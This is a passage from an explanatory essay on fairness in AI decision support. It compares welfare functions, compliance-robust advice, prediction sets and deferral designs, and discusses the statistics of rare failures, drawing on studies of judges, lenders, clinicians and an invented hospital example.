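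Valdrighi and colleagues found the same pattern with credit scores. With the egalitarian objective and a fairness weight near 0.4, the bank raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. With the Rawlsian objective, the cut-off stayed near 600. They prove that, in their model, putting more weight on Rawlsian fairness never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

One egalitarian reply comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that levelling down can make things better in one respect while making them worse overall. Someone who holds this view values other things besides equality and would not leave the doctors unaided just to close a gap. Maximising the average subject to a ceiling on the gap is roughly this position, and in the hospital this rule selects medium sets for any ceiling from 1.125 up to 5.

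Another reply is that a gap can itself hurt people when groups compete for the same thing, because one group's gain is the other's loss. For example, when older patients in the UK moved up the queue for donated livers, some younger patients waited longer. But then some people are actually worse off, so we could also object under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off patients. Wide sets involve no such competition.

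A more practical defence is that a gap puts pressure on designers. If a hospital refuses wide sets until the developer makes them useful to group B, the developer might offer medium sets instead. This seems right, since a large gap is often a sign that the AI agent learned from too few patients like those who are doing badly. It is a good argument for measuring the gap and asking what causes it, but a much weaker one for minimising it.

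### Priority for the worse-off group

The rival position replaces the average with a *welfare function*, which combines the groups' results into one number and gives extra weight to the groups that do badly. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the three main ones, which for two groups are as follows.

| Welfare function | What the designer maximises | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
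| Maximin | min(J_A, J_B) | Any gain to the worse-off group outweighs any loss to the other, as long as the order stays the same |
| Generalised Gini | w₁ × the lower average + w₂ × the higher average, with w₁ > w₂ > 0 | A point for the worse-off group counts more, at a fixed rate |
| Nash | J_A × J_B | Equal percentage gains count equally, so doubling one group's result makes up for halving the other's |

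Maximin is the rule usually associated with Rawls, though he proposed it for the basic institutions of a society and not for hospital software. The Gini function becomes maximin if w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. With more than two groups, it sorts them from worst to best and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

$$W(J) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, J_{(i)}, \qquad J_{(1)} \le J_{(2)} \le \dots \le J_{(n)}, \quad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0 .$$

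*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives three conditions that a fair solution should meet, and the Gini function satisfies all of them.

- *Efficiency*: if one group can do better without anyone doing worse, it should.
- *Impartiality*: it doesn't matter which group gets which result.
- *Equity*: moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their order.

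The main attraction of this approach is that its efficiency requirement rules out levelling down. Equity, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from a better-off group to a worse-off one that narrow the gap between them. If group A has 8 points and group B has 5, moving one point from A to B gives 7 and 6. The plain average stays at 6.5, but the Nash product rises from 40 to 42, and a Gini function with weights of 2/3 for the worse-off group and 1/3 for the better-off group rises from 6 to 6.33.

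*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works with a family of functions that lets a designer choose the degree of priority with one number, p:

$$W_p(J) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} .$$

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes maximin. Every p below 1 satisfies the equity condition.

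For the invented hospital, the results are as follows. The Nash rows show geometric means, to keep them on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Measure | Unaided | Narrow sets | Medium sets | Wide sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over groups | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Gini over groups, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 5.33 | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.63 |
| Nash over groups | 5.48 | 5.45 | 7.04 | 5.86 |
| Nash over all 100 patients | 5.76 | 0 | 7.32 | 6.42 |

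Every welfare function ranks medium sets highest. All except maximin also rank wide sets above unaided doctors, as efficiency requires. Maximin scores both at 5.0 because wide sets help only group A.

Much of this agreement comes from counting groups instead of patients. Group B has 20 of the 100 patients, so the ordinary average gives its result a weight of 0.2. If the hospital took the plain mean of the two group averages, medium sets would come out best, scoring 7.06 against 6.0 for narrow sets. The hospital can therefore prevent the ten deaths without giving priority to the worst off.

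### Fair chances and fair results

Chance complicates the choice of a welfare function. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin every week. If it lands heads, group A scores 10 and group B scores 0, and if it lands tails, the scores are reversed. Each group's expected score is 5, so maximin applied to the *expected* scores gives 5, the same as if both groups scored 5 every week. If the hospital instead applies maximin to each week's *actual* scores and then averages the results, it gets 0.

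In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the first method, saying that the second can't guarantee fair treatment. Their view is reasonable for delivery times or waiting times, because luck evens out over many weeks. It is much less reasonable when a score of 0 means death, because people in the losing group die before their luck can even out.

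The same paper points out that, with a function such as the Gini, the best next action may depend on how much each group has received so far. Its method therefore keeps a running total for each group and uses these totals to adjust the choices of an already trained AI agent. A hospital could then change its fairness aim without retraining the agent.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find that randomising can also make a policy fairer. A doctor with one free appointment a day could alternate between the two groups, which requires remembering whose turn it is, or toss a coin each morning. Both methods give the groups equal expected results, but only alternating guarantees that neither group goes many days in a row without an appointment.

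### Results from a simulation and a phone programme

A simpler way to protect the worst-off group is to set a minimum average reward that every group must receive. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) tests this in a small artificial network whose nodes belong to different groups. The policy with the highest total reward moves to a node of one group and stays there, earning an average reward of at most 0.3 and neglecting other groups. The researchers required an average of at least 0.04 for every group. Their algorithm met this minimum after a few rounds of training and continued to meet it.

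Raising the floor reduced the total reward and brought the groups' results closer together until they were equal. Setting the floor as high as possible is the same as maximin, so the experiment covers the full range between the two aims. In this network, giving the worst-off group enough priority leads to equal results, but that doesn't always happen. In the invented hospital, maximin still leaves a gap of 1.125 because no available setting would do more for group B.

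Armman, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to mothers by phone, and its staff also call some of the mothers who don't listen to many messages. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) uses data on 2,127 such mothers in Mumbai. Staff could make only 71 calls per round, enough to reach 3.3% of these mothers. Armman gives each mother a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone.

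The researchers' algorithm takes a broad instruction from experts and finds a reward that would produce the result they want. The instruction here was to move calls from mothers with scores of 0 or 1 to those with scores of 2 or 3. The resulting plan did this and left only 7 mothers with no chance of a call. Some mothers received fewer calls and listened to fewer messages, but this may be acceptable because Armman thinks the higher-risk mothers have more to gain.

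The comparison was a what-if analysis on programme data. It shows that a charity can direct help towards people in greater need without writing down a welfare function, but it does not show that the mothers or their babies became healthier.

Giving every mother the same 3.3% chance of a call would be fair in a different sense, and would be easy to check and explain. But mothers who would manage without a call would be as likely to get one as mothers who need it. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which studies the same kind of problem, notes that earlier work mostly guaranteed everyone a minimum chance of help, and proposes aiming for equal outcomes instead.

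### Objections to welfare functions

Maximin can impose a large loss on one group for a small gain to the worst off. Suppose a further setting gave every patient in the hospital a score of 6.6. Compared with medium sets, Group B's average would be 0.1 higher, a total gain of 2 points, while Group A would lose 82 points in total. This setting is still better under maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* criticises maximin on similar grounds, saying that it often leads to inefficient solutions overall. The Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 ranks medium sets higher, by 6.88 to 6.6, but someone has to justify those weights, as they would a penalty for death.

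The Nash function doesn't require choosing weights, but it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 50 to every score doesn't change how the patients fare or how the average, maximin and the Gini function rank the settings. But it makes the Nash function over patients switch to ranking narrow sets above medium ones, since a drop from 56 to 50 is a much smaller percentage than a drop from 6 to 0. The function also fails if scores are negative, like the rewards in the wildfire game. Two groups with rewards of −3 each have a product of 9, while two with −1 each have a product of 1, so maximising the product would favour more fire.

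Another problem is that a group's average can rise while some of its members do worse. Suppose a setting kept group A's scores the same as with medium sets, raised the ten patients in B1 to a score of 10 and lowered the ten in B2 to 3.2. Group B's average would rise from 6.5 to 6.6 and the gap would shrink. A gap limit and all three welfare functions over groups would favour the change, although the patients in B2 would do worse than with an unaided doctor.

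A hospital could use smaller groups, if it knew how to divide them, or apply the welfare function to individual patients. Applying the Nash function to patients would lead the hospital to reject this change. But if one of the 100 patients is certain to die whatever the hospital does, that function gives every setting a score of 0, so the hospital can't use it to choose between them. The Gini function over patients doesn't have this fault. If its weights fall only slowly from the worst-off patient to the best-off, everyone else's results also affect the score.

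## Whether limits on the advice still hold once a person decides

In Austria, a tool for profiling jobseekers gave women and non-Austrian citizens lower scores, and so lower priority for job training. The employment agency stressed that caseworkers made the decisions and the scores only informed them. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, asks whether the gap in scores would have led to discriminatory decisions. The scores alone are not enough to tell, because caseworkers could have corrected the gap, kept it or widened it.

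Researchers disagree about whether to place limits on the system's output or on the final decision. A designer can check the output on past cases before anyone uses the system. The final decision is what affects people, but it depends on how the human responds to the output. The same question arises for safety, since a doctor can still prescribe a dangerous dose even if a dosing tool never recommends one.

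### How fair advice can widen a gap

Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 60% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B. Her bank then buys a system that recommends approval for 70% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. This advice meets the standard of equal opportunity. But if she follows it only for group A, she will approve 70% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B, and the gap will double from 10 to 20 percentage points.

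This is *selective compliance*, where the human follows the advice in some cases or for some groups but not others. The table compares that system with one that recommends approval for 55% of each group.

| The officer follows the advice for | Gap with 70% advice | Gap with 55% advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 points | 10 points |
| Group A only | 20 points | 5 points |
| Group B only | 10 points, in B's favour | 5 points |
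| Both groups | 0 | 0 |

Both systems are fair on their own, but only the 55% system is certain not to make the officer's decisions less fair, because 55% lies between the officer's own two rates. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) uses a similar pair of cases to introduce its main result.

### Advice that no pattern of compliance can turn unfair

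Ge and colleagues call advice *compliance-robustly fair* if no pattern of compliance can make the gap between groups larger than the one the person produces alone. They prove that advice has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The gap in the advice itself is no larger than the person's own gap.
- For every type of case in the worse-treated group, the advice is at least as favourable as the person.
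- For every type of case in the better-treated group, the advice is no more favourable than the person.

A "type" here means people with the same recorded characteristics, such as education and past defaults. The guarantee also covers decision-makers who comply at random, average the advice with their own opinion, or follow it only when it is close to what they already thought.

This protection has drawbacks. If the officer wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant in group A, robust advice can't recommend a higher chance of approval, because the applicant belongs to the better-treated group. The 55% system recommends fewer approvals for group A than the officer would give unaided, which is a form of levelling down. If a person is already perfectly fair, the only robust advice is to repeat her own decisions.

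The designer also has to know how the person decides alone. If the estimate of her approval rates is off by up to ε, the gap can grow by up to 4ε. An error of 5 percentage points could therefore widen the loan officer's gap from 10 points to 30.

Designers would usually also like the advice to be fair in itself and more accurate than the person. Ge and colleagues prove that in some situations no advice can be robust and meet both of these aims. The conflict can arise when the person already decides almost as accurately as possible and the most accurate decisions are themselves unequal. In a simplified example, there are two equally large groups, and everyone in a group has the same chance of approval. The most accurate chances are 60% for group A and 50% for group B, while the officer's own figures are 61% and 50%. Robust advice has to stay between 50% and 61%, and advice that is fair in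 itself needs one figure for both groups. Any such figure is much further from the most accurate chances than the officer's own figures are.

The proof shows that this conflict can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The conflict disappears if the most accurate decisions already treat the groups equally, as long as the person is unfair and makes at least one kind of mistake that robust advice is allowed to correct. Ge and colleagues conclude that designers may do better to stop trying to make the advice fair on its own. This seems reasonable for a system that only advises, but risky if the bank might later let the same system decide by itself.

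### What judges did with risk scores

In July 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges identify people convicted of felonies who could safely avoid prison. According to Ge and colleagues' summary, Stevenson and Doleac later found that the tool brought no detectable benefit to public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high-risk scores than with Black defendants with the same scores.

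Albright and colleagues found something similar in Kentucky, where a risk tool increased racial disparities in initial bond decisions. Judges overrode its recommendations more often for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white ones. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the pattern, but judges in both states followed the recommendations selectively in the same way, even though the tools were different.

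This also happens outside courts. Ge and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI was much more accurate than the radiologists taking part, yet access to it didn't improve their diagnoses on average.

One study tested robust advice by simulating four tools on records of 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions by 206 judges between 2000 and 2004. It used the 15,106 decisions made before a tool was introduced in Virginia to estimate how each judge decided alone, and those from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when each judge followed that tool. It then compared results for 170 judges, measuring accuracy by whether defendants reoffended within three years of release.

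- *The actual tool* made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair.
- *The most accurate tool* improved accuracy significantly, but 54% of judges became less fair.
- *The most accurate tool that was fair in itself* helped on average, but 27% of judges became less accurate and 14% less fair.
- *The robust tool* improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge. Two of the 170 became slightly less fair, probably because of estimation error.

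The simulation assumes that judges would follow each new tool in the same cases as they followed the old one. The robust tool's fairness guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, but the other figures do, including the robust tool's gain in accuracy. A court might also find the robust tool hard to accept because the researchers built a separate version for each judge, so two judges could receive different advice about the same defendant. The advice can also differ between a Black and a white defendant with the same record.

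### Counting who takes up the treatment

Zhou proposes measuring fairness by who actually receives a treatment, since a designer controls only the recommendation. The expected benefit of recommending a treatment to someone is

$$s(x) = \kappa(x)\,\tau(x),$$

where κ is how much the recommendation raises her chance of taking the treatment and τ is how much the treatment would help her. Suppose a reminder raises Ana's chance of attending an appointment by 30 percentage points, and attending is worth 10 to her. It raises Ben's chance by only 10 points, but attending is worth 20 to him. The reminder is worth 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so a system that can send only one will send it to Ana, although Ben has more to gain from the appointment.

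If people in one group find it harder to act on recommendations, because they live further away or don't speak the language well, this rule will keep passing them over. Zhou therefore subtracts a penalty from the average outcome when take-up differs between groups. In a simulated example, treatment helped both groups equally, but a feature such as postcode affected who responded. Ignoring that feature cut the gap in recommendations from about 12 percentage points to 1 and lowered the average outcome by 1.4%.

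A trial in San Francisco sent text-message reminders to some food-benefit recipients, who must complete an interview each year to keep their benefits. Zhou reanalysed the data and found that, among the people a targeted system would select, white and nonwhite recipients stood to gain about equally from completing the interview, but the reminder raised attendance more for the white recipients. Among white recipients, those who would benefit most also tended to respond most to the reminder (a rank correlation of 0.68). This link was weaker among nonwhite recipients (0.45).

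An audit of this kind can help identify a remedy. Here the agency needs better outreach, such as help with scheduling or a phone call in the recipient's own language. It would need a better treatment if the current one worked less well for one group.

Zhou's method requires data on how people responded to past recommendations and assumes they will respond to new ones in the same way. Zhou says this makes it most suitable for small changes to an existing system. Robust advice doesn't need this assumption because it accounts for every possible response, including many that will never happen. A hospital with good records of how its doctors use a tool could reasonably prefer Zhou's approach, but a hospital introducing its first tool would not have those records.

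### Equal coverage and unequal benefits

Using a single threshold for everyone's prediction sets can give some groups lower coverage (how often a set contains the correct label). A common fairness proposal is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group so that coverage is equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how this limit on the system's output affects people's decisions.

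They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- *Photographs*: participants saw a picture of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The groups were younger, middle-aged, older and unknown age.
- *Biographies*: participants read a short biography and chose the occupation from 10 options. The groups were women and men.
- *Voices*: participants heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

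Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. One group had no help. The others saw ordinary conformal sets with a single threshold, sets with equalised coverage, or sets designed to minimise errors for a given average size. All the sets had a target coverage of 90%. After 20 practice questions, each person answered 50 more, giving 30,000 answers in total. The sets were advice, and participants could pick a label outside them.

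The researchers measured the benefit to each group with an *odds ratio*, the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. For photographs of younger people, sets with equalised coverage had an odds ratio of 1.37, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. For photographs of older people, the ratio was 0.91, which would lower the same 60% to about 58%. The highest ratio divided by the lowest is 1.51, and it would be 1 if every group benefited equally.

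| Task | Fewest errors for their size | Ordinary sets | Equalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalising coverage made the benefits less equal than ordinary sets did.

Cresswell and colleagues explain this by the size of the sets. When a classifier is less accurate for one group, a single threshold tends to leave that group with lower coverage. With the same classifier and scoring method, raising that coverage requires adding labels to the group's sets, while the easier group's sets can shrink. Someone who saw a photograph for one second gets much more help from a list of two occupations than from a list of six. The sets therefore become more useful for the group that the classifier already handled well and less useful for the other group.

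The measurements fit this account. In the photograph task, equalising coverage cut the largest gap in coverage between groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but raised the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The size gap also grew in the other tasks, from 0.03 to 0.43 labels for biographies and from 0.07 to 0.71 for voices. The researchers instead recommend equalising set size or how often a set contains a single label.

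Set size can't be the whole explanation, though. For biographies, the average size of the sets designed to make the fewest errors differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but their benefits were still as unequal as those of the sets with equalised coverage.

The experiment was well designed, with hypotheses and analysis plans registered in advance. However, some of the odds ratios were not statistically significant, including the one suggesting harm to older people. The ratio of the highest benefit to the lowest is only descriptive, and it tends to exceed 1 by chance, particularly with four groups. The consistent direction of the results across three tasks is better evidence than any single figure.

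Whether equalised coverage was worse also depends on the aim. For biographies, it raised the odds ratio for women from 1.46 to 1.91 and lowered it for men from 1.63 to 1.44. Someone who objects to levelling down could prefer equalised coverage here, because women gained a lot and the smaller of the two benefits hardly changed, from 1.46 to 1.44. That reason does not apply to the voice task, where the smaller benefit fell from 1.34 to 1.12.

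### Language models in place of participants

Trials with people are expensive, so in February 2026 some of the same researchers tried replacing the participants with language models. In *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the task, the case and the prediction set, then picks a label. A batch of 60,000 model answers cost as little as $1, compared with about £1,500 in payments for the 30,000 human answers.

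The next table shows how much more the most-helped group benefited than the least-helped group, as a percentage.

| Task | People, ordinary sets | People, equalised coverage | Models, ordinary sets | Models, equalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The models ranked the two methods in the same order as people did on all three tasks, but the size of the difference between methods was often far from what people showed. For biographies, the models showed almost no difference where people showed a clear one, and for voices they showed a larger difference than people did. Three matching rankings are also weak validation, since random guessing would produce them one time in eight.

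The low cost let the researchers compare five methods and add a fourth task, predicting income brackets, with groups defined by race. On every task, methods with more equal set sizes tended to produce more equal benefits, while methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal benefits. Label-clustered conformal prediction, which shares thresholds among labels of similar difficulty and does not use group membership, offered a good balance between fairness and usefulness.

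Using language models in place of people can show which methods deserve a trial with people, the only purpose for which Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend it, but not how large an effect a hospital should expect. They count it as an advantage that language models don't get tired or learn during the experiment, but doctors do both. A model's answers also can't show whether a particular judge trusts a risk score more for white defendants than for Black ones.

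### Recruiters and lenders as overseers

Human oversight is meant to catch biased recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested this with 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. Some decided alone, some saw grades from a "generic" AI, and others saw grades from a "fair" one.

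The generic AI used gender and nationality among its inputs. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI used neither input. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades.

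The AI still changed who was chosen.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Discriminated against women | Discriminated against Italians |

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI, even after a direct warning. Removing gender from the AI led to less biased decisions, which offers some support for limits on output, but that limit carried over to people's decisions only in part. It did not reduce nationality bias, where participants' own preferences played a role. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones.

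Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support a weaker claim. People's stated preferences influenced their choices, but by the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Choosing between two strangers from six facts is also much simpler than real recruitment. A recruiter who met the applicants might have better reasons to disagree with the AI, but also more opportunities for prejudice.

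### Withholding or flagging uncertain advice

A system could withhold its prediction when it is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares this design, called *selective abstention*, with *selective friction*, which shows the prediction alongside a yellow warning flag. Both use a threshold on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for an even chance. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the system would withhold or flag any prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

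The same threshold can affect groups differently, because predictions are often less certain for groups with less data. Suppose a bank's predictions are uncertain for 10% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, and that loan officers are right in 75% of these uncertain cases when they see the prediction and in 70% when they don't. Withholding the uncertain predictions then lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for group A and 1.5 points for group B. If officers are more accurate without the predictions, group B gains more instead. The effect depends on how accurate officers are on their own in those cases, and a designer can't learn that from the model's uncertainty.

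Sargeant and colleagues prefer flagging uncertain predictions to withholding them, mainly because withholding sends some groups into a separate and less consistent process more often. In their hypothetical loan and sentencing decisions, they worry most about a human overruling a model's uncertain but favourable prediction. A flag could encourage more overrides, and they cite evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

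Their argument is mostly legal, and they did not test either design on people. The recruitment experiment gives some reason to doubt that warnings work, though it used a general warning about bias rather than flags on particular cases. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS, it required five written warnings with every report. Sargeant and colleagues cite critics who doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score they have just read still influences them. Flags that appear too often will probably lose their effect.

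### Deferral trained with fairness terms

Madras and colleagues trained a deferral system with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that using this method requires information about each patient's group, which hospitals may not have.

Their own system, PecMan, uses group membership only in training. It works as follows.

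1. It trains a separate classifier for each group, such as women and men.
2. A gating model looks at each image and decides whether to use one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or both.
3. Another model combines the chosen answers into a final prediction.

The last two models are trained together with a loss that gives more weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. The hospital can set the minimum share of work that the AI should handle.

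The team tested PecMan on skin images, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. They scored each method on a measure that combines accuracy with equality between groups, averaged over different divisions of work between AI and clinicians. On skin images, PecMan scored 97.2, against 93.6 for the fair deferral method of Madras and colleagues. On the other three data sets, it led by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

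A program simulated the clinicians in these tests by changing some correct labels at random. The simulated clinicians were right 98% of the time on skin images and 95% on chest X-rays, whatever the patient's group. Accuracy differed by group only for mammograms, at 92% for patients aged 55 or under and 98% for older ones. Real clinicians make more mistakes on hard images, and may make more for some patient groups. Zhang and colleagues describe the simulation as a controlled way to compare methods, not a model of clinical behaviour.

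PecMan also avoids selective compliance, because it makes the final prediction itself and treats the answer of any clinician it consults as one more input. Many hospitals would dislike this arrangement. If a hospital let the clinician overrule the prediction, the measured fairness might no longer hold.

### What compulsory sets change

The designs differ in how much the person can undo, for good or ill.

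| Design | Can the person ignore it? | Can the person correct it? | What a designer can promise beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | Yes | Yes | Very little about final decisions |
| Robust advice | Yes | Yes | No wider gap between groups, if the estimate of the person's habits is right |
| Withheld or flagged advice | Yes | Yes | Very little about the uncertain cases |
| Deferral | Not in the AI's cases | Only in the cases passed on | Limits on the cases the AI decides |
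| Compulsory sets | No | Only within the set | Nobody takes an excluded option |

When a person must choose from a set of options, a ban on a particular option still holds completely, since a doctor cannot prescribe a dose that is not in the set. But a limit on how often something happens, or on the gap between groups, holds only in part once the person has chosen.

For example, a system could offer judges the same mix of sets for two groups of defendants. In each group, 50% of the sets contain only release, 20% contain only detention and 30% contain both. A judge who picks release for group A and detention for group B whenever she has the choice will release 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 30 points. With ordinary advice, the same judge could create a gap of any size.

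Narrower sets leave less room for such a gap, but they also make it harder for people to correct the system's mistakes, such as the missing treatment in the invented hospital.

Equal coverage may also matter more when sets are compulsory. In the photograph task, participants could choose a label outside an ordinary set, so they could still answer correctly when the set omitted the correct label. If the sets had been compulsory, every such omission would have caused an error, and no group's accuracy could have exceeded its coverage. Cresswell and colleagues did not test compulsory sets, so their advice to equalise set size instead of coverage may not apply there.

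The action-set system has an advantage here, because its designers choose the level of agency, ε, from trials with real people. If a hospital also recorded deaths and group averages in those trials, it could set its limits on final decisions, using measurements that already include the effects of any selective choices by its doctors. The limits would hold for later patients only if doctors kept choosing as they did in the trial. An average over doctors could also hide opposite biases. If half the doctors favoured group A by 10 points and the other half favoured group B by 10, the measured gap would be zero, so the hospital would need to check each doctor's decisions separately.

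## Whether rare failures and individual harm can be measured

A hospital that wants to limit the deaths, harm or gaps between groups that result from its doctors' final decisions has to measure them in a trial. A few hundred cases are usually enough for a fair estimate of an average, but too few to estimate well how often a one-in-a-thousand failure happens. However many cases the trial includes, it can't show how each patient would have done under the option she didn't get.

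### Why averages are easier

Every case in a trial helps the hospital estimate the average. In the invented hospital, scores with narrow sets have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. After 400 cases the standard error is 2.8/√400, or 0.14, so the measured average will usually be within 0.3 points of the true one. But a failure that occurs in 1 case in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in those 400 cases.

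Death rates are hard to measure when deaths are rare, but they are not inherently harder to measure than averages. One patient in ten dies with narrow sets, so a trial of 400 would show about 40 deaths. The same trial could not reliably distinguish the average of 7.5 for narrow sets from the average of 7.4 for medium sets. Detecting that difference would take about 7,000 patients per setting.

### The rule of three

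If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Observing n cases without a failure therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for samples of more than 30, as a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

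| Cases without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 400 | Above 0.75% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

The wildfire study had 400 games per setting. Even if none of those 400 had ended in disaster, the study could have ruled out only disaster rates above roughly 0.75%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 cases if one of them fails.

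The requirement applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule this way to age and gender subgroups. Group B makes up a fifth of the invented hospital's patients, so getting 3,000 clean cases from that group would mean treating about 15,000 patients.

The cases also have to be independent. If one doctor in ten has a dangerous habit and 15 doctors handle all 3,000 cases, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 has it. In the wildfire study, Straitouri and colleagues gave each player ten games at a mix of settings, which spreads each player's habits across the settings but does not make the 16,000 games fully independent.

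Testing many settings can also make some look safer than they are. If all 40 settings in a trial had a true failure rate of 0.75%, about two of them would show no failures in 400 cases each by luck. A hospital that picked a setting because of its clean record would be overconfident in its safety.

A count of zero harms also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients the study included and how long it followed them. For example, a trial that stops following patients at discharge will miss deaths that happen later at home.

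Some statisticians object to using the upper limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious-looking limit can backfire in later calculations, and that analysts should instead combine the data with what they already know. For example, a system might prevent 50 deaths per 10,000 patients but may also have a fatal fault that did not appear in 400 cases. A hospital that uses the upper limit of 0.75% will expect 75 deaths from the fault and reject the system. If the hospital instead treats every failure rate as equally likely before seeing the data, the expected rate after 400 clean cases is 0.25%, or 25 deaths, and the system looks worthwhile.

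But another common "neutral" starting point gives about 12 deaths. Because the answer depends on the starting assumption, the paper favours using real prior knowledge, which works well for a drug that resembles older drugs. For a new decision support system, much of that knowledge would come from the developer, so a regulator has good reason to insist on the limit as well.

The rule of three helps least when some failures would happen anyway. Some patients die in intensive care whatever the doctors do, so the hospital has to compare two death rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, it would need nearly 15,000 patients in each arm of a trial.

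### Each patient has only one outcome

A larger trial can measure rare failures, but it can't show which patients the system harmed, because each patient receives care either with the system or without it.

In the invented hospital, medium sets leave the ten patients in block A2 worse off than an unaided doctor would. If a perfect trial, so large that chance played no part, compared medium sets with unaided doctors but recorded only the patients' scores, it would give these results per 100 patients.

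| Score | Unaided | Medium sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 90 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 70 |

The ten patients who score 5 with medium sets might be the ten who would have scored 4 with an unaided doctor, in which case nobody is worse off. Or they might be ten of the 90 who would have scored 6, in which case 10% of patients are worse off. Any share between 0% and 10% fits the results equally well. The true share in this example is 10%, but the hospital couldn't learn that from the scores.

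It could learn the harmed share by also recording whether each patient is in group A or group B. Every group A patient scores 6 with an unaided doctor, so the ten group A patients who score 5 with medium sets must have lost a point. In group B, nobody scores above 6 unaided or below 6 with medium sets, so nobody loses points. The harmed share is therefore exactly 10%.

### The tightest possible bounds

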